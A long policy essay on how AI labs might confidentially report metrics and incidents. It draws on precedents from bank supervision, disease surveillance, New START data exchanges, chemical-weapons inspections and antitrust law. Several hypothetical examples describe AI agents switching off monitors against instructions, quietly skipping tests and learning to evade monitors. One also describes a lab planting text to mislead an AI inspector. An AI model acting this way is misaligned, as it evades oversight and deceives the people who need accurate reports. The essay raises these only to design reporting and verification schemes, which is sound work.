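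A 2010 law requires the Fed to name each bank that borrows from it about two years after the loan. By then the news is unlikely to cause a run, but bankers still worry about how the loan will look. Before 2020, outsiders could sometimes guess the borrower much sooner, because the Fed's weekly accounts showed lending by each of its 12 regional banks, and a sudden jump in one region pointed to the few large banks there. In 2020 the Fed merged loans with other assets in the regional figures. Labs would have similar worries about reporting AI incidents, so naming them even two years later could reduce the number of reports.

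In *Cryptography and the Economics of Supervisory Information*, a 2013 working paper for the Treasury's Office of Financial Research, Flood, Katz and colleagues explain why it is hard to balance confidentiality and transparency. Supervisors must protect what examiners see, but investors can only discipline a badly run bank if they know enough about it. Flood and colleagues argue that these competing demands push information policy to either complete secrecy or full publication. They think limited sharing would often make everyone better off, and they propose secure computation and statistical privacy as ways to do it.

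Supervisors have mostly reached that middle ground with simpler tools, such as delays and summaries. They have little need for cryptography to collect the data because examiners already have a legal right to see it. Cryptography would be more useful to labs in a voluntary or cross-border pool, where no single body has such a right.

### Examiners who had the data

Resident examiners work on the premises of the largest banks all year. They read internal reports, attend meetings, question staff and can ask for any record. Obstructing them is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Agencies rotate the examiners every few years so that they don't come to see things the bank's way.

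Even a large team of examiners can miss problems. The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when a trading unit in London lost roughly $6 billion. Senate investigators later found that the bank had left the unit out of some regular reports and that the OCC had not pressed for the missing data. Unlike the OCC, six METR staff at Anthropic have no legal right to demand a missing report.

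Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had the information they needed to act before it failed. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Its public accounts for that year disclosed about $15 billion of losses that it had not deducted from its $16 billion of shareholders' equity. Examiners had noticed weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk in 2020 and 2021, but issued no formal finding about them until November 2022. They also spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement action that they never completed. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and the bank failed the next day.

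Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed, about three times as many as its peers, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. In its April 2023 review, the Fed blamed the bank's managers, weakened regulations and its own staff (Fortune, 2023). The Fed released the review with many documents that would normally have stayed secret, so outsiders could judge the supervisors' work only after the collapse.

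A second, independent review of Silicon Valley Bank's supervision began under Bowman. EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026) covers its initial findings. The review relies heavily on three earlier government reports (Campbell, 2026, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*). People still disagree about the cause of the bank's failure. A letter to Bowman on the Senate Banking Committee's website notes that two official reviews also blamed the Fed's 2019 decision to loosen its rules, while Bowman puts more weight on examiners who spent their time on minor matters. In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC told their examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). That might have helped at Silicon Valley Bank, but a narrow focus could miss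 a danger nobody has identified yet, which is a bigger worry with a technology as new as AI.

In 1991, Congress tried to keep supervisors from hesitating by requiring restrictions that tighten automatically as a bank's capital falls below set levels. Silicon Valley Bank never triggered them, because the official capital figure ignored its losses on bonds. An AI law could include a similar trigger, for example by requiring a lab to slow its agents down if people reviewed less than 1% of the agents' work. But this trigger would also fail if the lab could count a one-second glance as a review.

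### What would be different with AI labs

Aggregate figures can conceal individual banks because there are so many of them. In a group of 200 banks, the performance report drops the ten at each end before averaging, but dropping 5% from each end of a group of five labs wouldn't remove even one. Reporting that 80% of large banks are well managed conceals which ones aren't, whereas the same figure for five labs would mean that exactly one isn't.

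Banks also had common accounting rules long before anyone compared banks on a public website. A regulator can define a bad loan as one whose borrower is 90 days late, and an auditor can count the days. Research speedup has no such definition yet. A regulator could begin with figures closer to ordinary accounting, such as spending on compute, hours of chip time and staff numbers, and add research speedup once labs had measured it the same way for a few years.

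Banks take examiners' questions seriously because the examiners' agencies can fine a bank more than $1 million a day for knowingly false reports, remove its executives or end its deposit insurance. Few banks could survive losing that insurance. An AI lab needs no charter or insurance to train a model. Unless Congress gave a regulator the power to stop a training run or a release, a lab could leave the problems in a critical report unfixed, as Silicon Valley Bank did with its 31 supervisory findings.

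## How disease surveillance pools reports from reluctant reporters

Public health agencies collect sensitive reports but have much less power than bank examiners. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) can't order a state to report a case of measles, and the World Health Organization (WHO) can't force a government to admit to an epidemic. Both still receive reports from almost everywhere, so they are a useful precedent for a pool that labs could refuse to join.

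### From the doctor's office to the national count

Suppose a doctor suspects that a child has measles.

1. The doctor phones the local or state health department, as state law requires. MedlinePlus, a US government health website, explains that the duty falls on the doctor, not the patient. Some diseases, such as gonorrhoea, need only a written report.
2. The laboratory that tests the child's sample must also report a positive result, so the department learns of the case even if the doctor forgets.
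3. Health department staff interview the family, look for other people who may have caught the disease, and use a national definition to class the case as confirmed, probable or suspected.
4. The state removes the child's name and address and sends CDC a record with details such as age, sex and county. This step is voluntary.
5. CDC adds the case to its provisional weekly figures and later to a final count for the year.

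CDC's *National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System (NNDSS)* lists 50 states, New York City, Washington DC and five territories as contributors. They have good reasons to cooperate, since CDC helps pay for their disease tracking and a state that can see measles spreading next door has time to prepare. But each state decides what its doctors must report. Some don't require reports of valley fever, a fungal lung infection, so their cases never reach CDC.

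AI labs could copy the second step, in which two parties report the same event. If a lab and its cloud provider both reported how much compute the lab had rented, a false figure from either would not match the other's. A lab that owns its data centres would need a different second source, such as its electricity supplier.

### Agreeing on what counts as a case

The CDC and a council of state epidemiologists review the list of nationally notifiable diseases every year. Their case definitions combine symptoms, laboratory results and contact with known patients. The definitions are meant to make counts consistent, and a doctor may well treat someone who doesn't meet them.

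A new definition can change a count even if the disease hasn't spread. In 2022, states where Lyme disease is common began counting cases from laboratory results alone, without checking each patient's symptoms. The national count that year was about 69% above the 2017 to 2019 average, and the CDC attributed the increase mostly to the new method. If a pool of labs changes a definition, it should count under both the old and new definitions for a year, so that readers can see how much of the change in the count is real.

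Labs could define an incident of AI misbehaviour more easily than a research speedup. For example, they could call an incident confirmed if logs show that an agent switched off a monitor against its instructions, probable if the monitor failed while the agent was working on it and nobody found another cause, and suspected if an employee described it but no logs survive. Without shared definitions, one lab might report 400 blocked commands while another reported only the three that did damage.

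Even good definitions don't produce complete counts. CDC thinks doctors probably report plague and rabies when they diagnose them but are less likely to report milder diseases, and many patients with mild symptoms never see a doctor. CDC estimates that Salmonella infects more than a million Americans a year, but states report about 60,000 cases. AI labs would probably show the same pattern, because staff will report an agent that deletes a database and ignore one that quietly skips a test. A lab that looks harder will also find more incidents, so a high count could reflect good monitoring.

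### Protecting patients and hospitals

Removing names doesn't always hide a patient, because neighbours may recognise the only 104-year-old in a small county. Agencies therefore withhold small counts. CDC's public database of deaths hides any state or county figure below ten. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, withholds counts from 1 to 10, along with any percentage that would let readers calculate them. If only five labs pooled their reports, a threshold of ten would hide every count of labs.

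Agencies relax these rules when a warning matters more. CDC's weekly tables show single cases of some diseases by state because doctors there need to know about them quickly.

Hospitals also have secrets, and their infection rates are closer to what AI labs want to hide. In 1970 CDC began collecting figures from volunteer hospitals on infections patients caught during treatment. Each hospital could compare its rate with the pooled rate without revealing its own to the public. The Public Health Service Act lets CDC promise to use information that identifies a person or institution only for the purpose for which CDC collected it, unless that person or institution consents. An AI law could borrow this wording to limit what other agencies do with labs' filings.

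The hospital scheme later became less private. Medicare now publishes each hospital's results by name, and since 2011 it has paid less to hospitals that don't report certain infections through CDC's system. Compulsory reporting has not guaranteed accuracy. Connecticut required hospitals to report one type of bloodstream infection from 2008, but when the state checked patients' records from late that year, it found that hospitals had reported only about half the cases. Honest mistakes in applying a complicated definition can cause such a gap as easily as concealment can.

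### Sampling instead of counting everything

CDC can't count every case of flu because most people who catch it stay at home, so it relies on a sentinel network, a sample of clinics that report regularly. Each week, more than 3,000 clinics and practices tell CDC how many patients they saw and how many had a fever with a cough or sore throat. They send only these totals, not patient records. A clinic with 60 such patients among 2,000 visits has a rate of 3%.

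Clinics see different kinds of patients, so the CDC compares each region with its own level in past weeks when little flu was circulating. Similarly, labs that measure research speedup differently could each report whether their figure had risen well above its past range, and the pool would publish how many had. This would show acceleration before the labs had agreed on a definition of speedup, but a lab that was already very fast would look the same as a slow one if neither was speeding up.

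Sampling could also replace full disclosure inside a lab. Suppose a lab's agents run 100,000 sessions a day, and an evaluator picks 1,000 at random and finds that agents broke a rule in 20. The estimated rate is 2%, give or take about 0.9 percentage points, and the evaluator has seen none of the other 99,000 sessions. The evaluator has to choose the sessions, because a lab would be tempted to pick its best-behaved ones. The flu network has a similar weakness, because its sentinel clinics volunteer.

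A random sample easily misses rare events, both in disease surveillance and in audits of a lab's records. Health agencies therefore sample flu cases but count every known case of rabies. Labs could likewise sample routine misbehaviour and report every serious incident.

### Reporting an outbreak to the world

The International Health Regulations (2005) are the main rules for reporting between countries, and they bind nearly every government. WHO's *Reporting events* lists four questions for officials to ask about an event: whether it is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to travel or trade restrictions. If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing the event. Countries must always report some diseases, including smallpox and SARS. The question about restrictions is awkward because it makes the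 consequence a country most wants to avoid one reason it must report.

The regulations don't depend entirely on governments' honesty, because WHO can also use news stories, reports from other countries and other unofficial sources. It must first ask the government concerned to verify the report, and the government has 24 hours to reply with what it knows. In 2022, 66% of replies arrived within 24 to 48 hours, according to WHO's regional office for the Americas (PAHO, 2023). KFF's *The International Health Regulations and the U.S.* (2024) notes that nobody can enforce these duties.

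In return, governments get some confidentiality. Under the text in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), WHO generally can't share a government's notification with other countries unless the government agrees or one of these conditions applies:

- WHO has declared an international emergency.
- WHO has confirmed that the disease is spreading between countries.
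- Control measures are unlikely to work, or the country can't carry them out.
- Travel or trade from the area calls for immediate international controls.

WHO can then tell the public too, but only if other information about the event is already public and people need an authoritative account. A law on AI filings could include a similar list of conditions, which a lab would know before it filed. For example, a lab's incident report might stay secret until the same fault appeared at a second lab or the first lab admitted that it couldn't contain the problem.

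### What silence and honesty cost

China's handling of SARS, a severe lung infection, shows why WHO needs unofficial sources. The first known case occurred in southern China on 16 November 2002, but the provincial government told Beijing only on 8 February 2003, according to *China's Engagement with Global Health Diplomacy*. The paper also describes how China obstructed WHO's investigators. The wider world first heard of the disease on 10 February through ProMED-mail, an independent service that circulates news of outbreaks. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* attributes the delay to fear of political and economic consequences, and counts 8,422 SARS cases and 916 deaths worldwide.

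The regulations in force at the time covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no duty under them to report SARS. Its counts also left out patients in military hospitals in Beijing. A retired army surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists about these patients in April. On 20 April the government raised Beijing's count from 37 to 339 and removed the health minister and the city's mayor. China then introduced strict reporting deadlines. By 2020 doctors had two hours to report a case of COVID-19, according to *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19*. But WHO learned of the first cluster in Wuhan from a notice on a city website and a ProMED post.

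The fear of economic harm was realistic. *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* reports that hotels in China lost 80% of their guests during the SARS outbreak, and puts the cost to the world economy at an estimated $40 billion.

South Africa lost business despite reporting a new variant quickly and openly. In November 2021 scientists there and in Botswana identified the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus within a week of noticing a rise in cases, and notified WHO immediately (*Rapid epidemic expansion of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant in southern Africa*). Britain stopped flights from the region almost at once, and many other countries followed. About 600 tourism businesses lost over 1 billion rand (about $62 million) in bookings in 48 hours, according to a survey reported by Bizcommunity. IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted 78 countries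 with bans still in place on 5 January 2022.

DIRCO's *South Africa’s response to travel restrictions imposed by several countries* (2021), a foreign ministry statement, called the travel bans "akin to punishing South Africa" for its ability to detect new variants. The ministry had a point, because Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples from 19 and 23 November, before South Africa reported it to WHO on the 24th. Britain lifted its ban on 15 December, when Omicron was already the dominant variant there, according to *Omicron*.

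Meier, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2022) warn in *Travel restrictions and variants of concern* that travel bans have discouraged countries from reporting outbreaks. They accept that some bans slowed the spread of COVID-19 and that the regulations allow restrictions if evidence supports them and no milder measure would work. Governments have broken these rules before. *Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* found that 23% of countries with accessible information on their policies banned foreigners arriving from the worst-affected countries. The Omicron bans don't seem to have deterred South Africa's scientists from reporting, as they reported two more variants the following April. The bans may have done more to discourage governments that were already reluctant to report.

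The same calculation applies to a lab. Suppose being the first to report a serious incident would cost it $100 million in lost business, while hiding the incident would cost $200 million if the truth came out. If the chance of discovery is 30%, hiding costs $60 million on average, so the lab has a financial reason to say nothing. A regulator could remove that reason by raising the chance of discovery above 50%, using tips from employees and outsiders as WHO uses unofficial reports, or by bringing the cost of reporting first below $60 million.

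The regulator could do that by asking every lab the same question as soon as one lab reports a problem. If a lab reported that its agents had learned to evade a common type of monitor, the regulator would give the others a few days to run the same test and would publish nothing until they had answered. The first lab to report might be the one with the best tests, as South Africa was among the countries with the best sequencing. The delay might be too long if the danger is urgent, and the regulator can't stop customers from leaving a lab once its name is public.

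### New rules and a missing member

WHO's members amended the regulations in 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025. The amendments created a higher level of alert, the pandemic emergency. They also changed "may" to "should" in two places, so governments should now consult WHO about events that don't require a notice, and WHO should share what it knows if a government refuses its help and the risk is large enough. A new committee of member countries will oversee how governments carry out the rules but can't punish them.

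Eleven countries rejected the amendments, and the earlier versions still apply to them, according to a WHO statement in New Vision. The United States, one of the eleven, announced in January 2026 that it had left WHO, although WHO questions whether it can leave without paying what it owes. KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2026) reports that the Trump administration no longer considers itself bound by the regulations and has explored getting outbreak data through deals with individual countries.

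Separate deals could give the United States information quickly, but a country might then tell one partner about an outbreak and not the others. Depending on one large donor is also risky. The United States had been WHO's largest donor, and WHO cut 22% of its staff in the first half of 2025. A pool for AI labs would face the same risk if it drew most of its budget from one lab or one government.

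### Why labs are a harder case

A clinic gains little competitive advantage from learning how many measles cases another clinic reported, and both benefit from the warning. A lab that shares how it divides its compute, however, reveals its plans to rivals.

Patients and clinics are also hard to single out in national figures because there are so many of them. If the flu network covers 2 million visits in a week, a clinic with 500 can't change the national rate by more than 0.025 percentage points, whatever it reports. Countries don't have this protection, because an outbreak warning is of little use without a place name, and a handful of labs is too few to provide it.

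## How rival states exchange military data

From 2011 until early 2023, the United States and Russia sent each other detailed lists of their long-range nuclear weapons twice a year, and kept most of the figures from everyone else. They used no intermediary, and sharing only a combined total would have hidden nothing, since each country could subtract its own figures. Frontier labs would mostly be more willing to share their metrics with outsiders than with each other. The case is still useful because the two governments distrusted each other and had to find ways to check each other's figures.

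### What New START exchanged

New START, the treaty behind the exchange, took effect in February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, counting those out of service. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* describes its five checks as cheaper and simpler than those of START, the treaty it replaced.

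1. Each side gave the other a database of its missiles, launchers, bombers and warheads, with their types and locations, and updated it every March and September.
2. Between updates, each side notified the other when a weapon moved or changed status. By April 2022 they had exchanged 23,609 notices, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War*, or about six a day.
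3. Every missile and bomber carried a unique number. If inspectors ever found a missile whose number wasn't in the database, they would have proof of cheating.
4. Each side could inspect the other's sites 18 times a year. Ten visits were for bases with weapons in service, and eight were for sites that held only weapons out of service.
5. The two sides swapped telemetry, the performance data a missile transmits during a test flight, for an equal number of launches, up to five a year. The country that launched the missiles chose which flights to share.

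Satellite images can show how many launchers a country has, but not how many warheads sit under a missile's nose cone. At a missile base, the host therefore told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile to check. The host removed its nose cone and covered the warheads, so the inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

A small sample was enough because only large-scale cheating would have been worthwhile. If Russia had secretly added warheads to a tenth of its missiles, ten inspections a year, each of one randomly chosen missile, would have had about a 65% chance of finding at least one of them in the first year and a 96% chance over three years. Russia could probably have overloaded two or three missiles without being caught, but it would have gained almost nothing.

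The treaty also counted every bomber as one warhead, although an American B-52 can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles. Neither side kept its bombers loaded from day to day, so a more accurate count would have been hard to define and even harder to check. The rule was crude, but both countries applied it the same way. Labs that can't agree on how to measure research speedup could similarly agree to count the compute their agents use without supervision.

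The public saw only totals. Each country could publish more about its own forces if it wished, but not about the other's.

| Date | US warheads | US missiles and bombers | Russian warheads | Russian missiles and bombers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | 1,800 | 882 | 1,537 | 521 |
| Early 2022 | 1,515 | 686 | 1,474 | 526 |

The 2011 totals, from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting*, put the United States over the treaty's limits, which it did not have to meet until 2018. Readers can tell from the 2022 totals that Russia had an average of about 2.8 warheads per missile or bomber, but not which missiles carried the most. After the first exchange, Kristensen reported in *New START Data Exchange* that American officials expected the public numbers to be very general. He asked whether the treaty would leave the world better or worse informed.

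### When one side stopped

The two countries paused inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. It kept sending data, and in September it declared 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, but without inspections the US could no longer check that number. According to the Arms Control Association, the US government wrote in its next report on the treaty that it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit throughout 2022, although it thought Russia was probably within it at the end of the year.

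Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023. Russia then stopped sending notifications, database updates and telemetry, according to the State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025), though it promised to keep to the treaty's limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data that March. It then published its totals, which the State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) describes as a small portion of what it was withholding from Russia. In June it also stopped sending notifications and telemetry and refused inspections on its territory. The Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal* describes the U.S. countermeasures as reversible.

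The exchange had worked because each side got as much as it gave, and the American response followed that rule. A pool of labs could likewise show its results only to labs that contribute. But this pressures only a country or lab that wants the data, and Russia evidently decided it could do without it. A lab that knows it is far ahead might also decide it doesn't need to know its rivals' speedups.

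New START expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. After the six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main provisions in force for a time, but Washington had declined because it wanted a better agreement that included China. China has little reason to accept limits, since it has more than 600 warheads while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

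On 19 November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The twice-yearly data exchange has not resumed.

### Inspecting chemical plants without taking their secrets

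AI labs' metrics belong to companies, so the closest match in arms control is not a nuclear treaty, which covers government weapons, but the Chemical Weapons Convention. In force since 1997, it allows inspections of private chemical plants because many ordinary products require chemicals that could also be used in weapons. Phosgene, for example, killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague acts as an intermediary, but the convention keeps the sensitive information it receives to a minimum to reduce the risk of leaks.

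Companies report to their own government, which passes the declarations to the OPCW. A plant that makes phosgene gives its yearly output only as a range: 30 to 200 tonnes, 200 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, or above 100,000. The OPCW can tell which plants matter, but a rival that obtained the form couldn't work out the plant's exact output.

An annex on confidentiality governs what happens next.

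- The OPCW may ask only for the information it needs, and the country that supplies it can mark it as confidential.
- Staff see confidential information only if their work requires it, and sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave.
- A country gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee receives clearance to see confidential information about activities on its territory.
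- The head of the OPCW must investigate suspected leaks, and a special commission settles disputes between countries.

The convention also lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to whether banned or controlled substances are present. In return, the inspectors can choose which buildings to enter. As of 2025 no member had demanded a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well these rules would work in a real dispute.

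The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has carried out about 241 routine inspections a year at some 5,000 industrial sites, so the average site has roughly a 5% chance of a visit in any year. Its instruments can run in a blinded mode, in which software compares a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and shows the inspector only the matches, so the inspector doesn't see, for example, a plant's secret paint recipe.

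A 1998 US statute exempts companies' confidential information from the Freedom of Information Act and lets a company seek compensation from the US government if an OPCW employee leaks its trade secrets. Congress could promise labs the same compensation, which would give the government a financial reason to guard their figures. The statute goes too far in barring inspectors from sending samples to laboratories outside the United States, because this prevents foreign experts from retesting disputed results in their own laboratories.

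These rules are much better at protecting secrets than at detecting false declarations. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. Six months later, attackers in England used Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union that Russia had never declared.

American chemical manufacturers supported the Chemical Weapons Convention after helping to shape its inspection rules. But in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against a system for verifying the ban on biological weapons, because they feared losing trade secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes this opposition and recommends that inspectors visit only the largest data centres, under rules that protect companies' secrets.

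### A yes or no about a warhead

New START's inspectors could count covered objects but could not confirm that each was a real warhead. That would matter under a treaty that required countries to dismantle warheads, since a country could hand over fakes. Measuring an object's radiation could show whether it was real, but a full measurement would also reveal how much plutonium the weapon contains and how its designers arranged it.

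States can solve part of this problem with an information barrier, a sealed device that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices from 1996. One design tested whether an object contained plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than 2 kilograms of it. Labs could pool figures in secure enclaves, which do a similar job for data.

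The host worries that the device secretly records the measurement, and the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to show green. One remedy is to build many copies and choose among them at random. Suppose the host supplies ten, and the inspectors take five home to dismantle and use one of the others. If the host has rigged five, the chance that none of them is dismantled is 1 in 252. If it has rigged one, the chance that the inspectors use it is 1 in 10.

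The criteria are another weak point. A crude lump of weapons-grade plutonium would get a green light although it isn't a warhead. Tighter criteria would reject more fakes, but they would also reveal more about the real weapons that pass.

### A test that never records the secret

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to compare two warheads without producing a readable measurement of either one. Their method, published in *Nature*, borrows from zero-knowledge proofs, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

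The inspectors start with a warhead they accept as genuine, perhaps one they picked at random from a missile in service, and want to know whether a second object matches it. A machine fires neutrons through each object into a grid of detectors, and the resulting pattern would normally reveal the design. The numbers below are invented and are for a single position in the grid.

1. A genuine warhead lets 1,200 neutrons through at this position. The host knows this and secretly loads two detectors with 3,800 counts each.
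2. The inspectors decide at random which detector goes behind the genuine warhead and which goes behind the object under test.
3. If both objects are genuine, both detectors end up at about 5,000, a total that everyone agreed on in advance.
4. If the second object is a fake that lets 2,000 neutrons through, its detector reads about 5,800. Chance alone rarely moves a count of 5,000 by more than about 200, so the fake stands out.

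The host could try to cheat by loading one detector with 3,000 counts, so that the fake warhead also produces a reading of 5,000. But the inspectors might place that detector behind the genuine warhead, where it would read 4,200. The host has a 50% chance of getting away with this once and less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting away with it ten times in a row. If every detector reads 5,000, the inspectors learn nothing about the genuine warhead's 1,200 counts. The random variation in the readings reveals nothing either, because it depends only on the total.

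Glaser and colleagues tested the idea with computer simulations. In 2016 a team that included Glaser and Goldston tried it with real neutrons and told apart different arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes. The method shows only that two objects match, so it fails if the reference warhead is a fake.

### What a lab's rivals could check

Cryptographers have had a digital version of these proofs since the 1980s. A lab could seal its research speedup and prove that the sealed number is above 2 without revealing whether it is 2.1 or 10. This would help a pool that publishes how many labs have passed a threshold, since no lab could report a result that contradicted its sealed figure. But the proof would not show that the sealed figure is accurate, because the lab enters it itself. Warhead inspectors can measure the neutrons a warhead emits or blocks, which don't depend on what its owner declares.

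Arms control works best for things that a suspicious rival can observe for itself, and labs' figures vary a great deal in this respect.

| Figure | What a rival could check |
|---|---|
| Missile launchers | Satellite photographs |
| Warheads on a missile | A count of covered objects on a missile that the inspectors choose |
| Chips in a data centre | The building's size, power supply and cooling from outside; serial numbers inside |
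| Division of compute | Power use over time; a second run of some of the logged work |
| Research speedup | Indirect signs only, such as how quickly released models improve |

The proposed checks on compute come mainly from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Training a model and serving customers draw power in different patterns, so a power meter could help distinguish the two, although the institute says nobody knows whether this would still work if a lab disguised its workload. A lab would find it harder to cheat a check that re-ran a small random share of its work. One optimistic estimate is that only about 50 people work on such methods, none of which is mature. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections of data centres could often be used instead.

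Inspectors can't photograph or count a research speedup, and two honest inspectors might estimate it differently even after checking the same records. States that distrust each other would do better to exchange the inputs to that estimate and let each side work out the speedup itself.

Labs could also copy the treaty's layers of disclosure by publishing totals, giving the detailed figures to a regulator or evaluator, and showing raw records only to inspectors who choose which sites to visit.

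### Would the United States and China exchange AI figures?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two sides would exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. It mentions no exchange of figures. The incident channel resembles the offices in Washington and Moscow that relayed notifications under New START, and it could later carry more routine reports.

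*The Closing Window* (2026) goes further and suggests that major powers tell each other where their main AI data centres are and send updates on what their internal AI systems can do. The exchange would build trust for a later agreement and help each country judge whether the others were getting close to something catastrophic. A satellite can confirm the location of a large data centre, but a government could play down its unreleased models to avoid alarm or exaggerate their abilities to look strong, and its rivals would struggle to tell.

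*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty under which both countries would receive declarations, monitoring data and inspection results, and each would run its own checks. A clause borrowed from earlier nuclear treaties would let each side watch the other by satellite and forbid interference. The data would show whether anyone was breaking the draft's restrictions, so a country would not need to reveal the pace of its permitted research.

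The Institute for Progress recommends that the two governments discuss in their dialogue which verification tools they would accept. One candidate is a trusted AI inspector, which would work like an information barrier. It would read a lab's confidential records, report only that nobody had broken the agreement, and then erase its memory. It could weigh messy evidence that a simple program couldn't, so it might be able to assess a claim about research speed. But the lab could plant text in its records to mislead the inspector, and each government would worry about who had trained the inspector.

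Some critics doubt that arms control is the right model. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that it is a mistake to count and cap a general-purpose technology like AI as if it were a weapon, and that China would gain from any slowdown because it is behind. This objection is strong against counting capabilities but weaker against exchanging data on compute, which the institute lists among the inputs that countries compete over, because people can count chips. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want talks between the two countries to remain a modest exchange of technical practices on shared dangers such as cyberattacks, without negotiated commitments.

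Even if the American government were willing to share data on how labs divide their compute, it would have little to send, because as of early December 2026 no federal law required labs to report it. The Chemical Weapons Convention addressed this problem by requiring every member to set up a national authority that collects declarations from companies. A similar American office could convert each lab's figures into broad ranges before sending them abroad.

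## What competition law allows

Frontier labs compete with each other, and most countries restrict what competitors may tell one another. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An arrangement to swap data counts as an agreement even if nobody promises to raise prices or cut output, and a court can find it illegal if it weakens competition.

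Suppose two labs each plan to spend an extra $2 billion on their next training run, fearing that the other's research has sped up. They join a pool, learn that research speedups have hardly changed, and each cut the extra spending to $1 billion. Neither lab promised the other anything, but customers get a weaker model or wait longer for a good one. Antitrust law counts the slower pace as harm, though people worried about AI safety might welcome it. The law also protects employees. If labs pooled data on researchers' salaries, each could see how little it needed to offer.

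### How courts judge an exchange

The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that exchanging data, even on prices, isn't automatically illegal. Judges apply the rule of reason, under which the plaintiff must first show that the exchange harmed competition or probably would. The companies can then argue that it also helped competition, and the plaintiff can respond that a less harmful exchange would have helped as much.

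In *Maple Flooring* (1925), 22 manufacturers with about 70% of the market circulated average costs and past sales through a trade association, which also made the statistics public. The Supreme Court allowed it. In *Container Corporation* (1969), 18 makers of cardboard boxes with about 90% of the market in the southeastern states told each other, on request, the latest price they had charged a particular customer. The Court ruled against them, although they had never agreed to stick to any price.

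*Todd v. Exxon* (2001) resembles a pool of labs' metrics because the data went through a consultant. An employee alleged that 14 oil companies, which together employed 80% to 90% of the relevant workers, shared current and planned salaries, sometimes as averages covering as few as three companies. A federal appeals court revived the lawsuit, which a lower court had dismissed. The judges were more suspicious of current data than of old data, of specific figures than of broad averages, and of results that only the participants could see than of public ones.

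Market concentration matters because companies can react to each other more easily when there are few of them. American merger reviewers measure it by squaring each company's market share in percentage points and adding the results. They consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Five labs splitting a market equally would score 5 × 20², or 2,000, and four would score 2,500. Unequal shares would raise the score, while competition from Chinese labs and smaller companies would lower it.

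### The old safe harbour

From the 1990s until 2023, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that, barring extraordinary circumstances, they would not challenge companies' surveys that met every condition on a short list. They wrote the conditions for hospitals and doctors who shared prices and pay, but lawyers in other industries came to rely on them too.

| Condition | Four labs | Five labs |
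|---|---|---|
| A third party runs the survey | Met with an intermediary | Met with an intermediary |
| The data are more than three months old | Met if the pool waits | Met if the pool waits |
| At least five contributors stand behind each statistic | Not met | Met until one leaves |
| No contributor accounts for more than 25% of a statistic | Met only if all count equally | Met by a simple mean, but not by a total of very unequal figures |
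| Nobody can identify a contributor's figure | Doubtful | Doubtful |

Four labs would be too few to pass. Five could pass with a simple mean of research speedups, because each would have a weight of 20%, below the 25% limit. A total of compute budgets would fail if the labs spent $30 billion, $12 billion, $1 billion, $0.6 billion and $0.4 billion, because the largest would supply 68% of it. An average weighted by headcount would also fail if one lab employed more than a quarter of the researchers.

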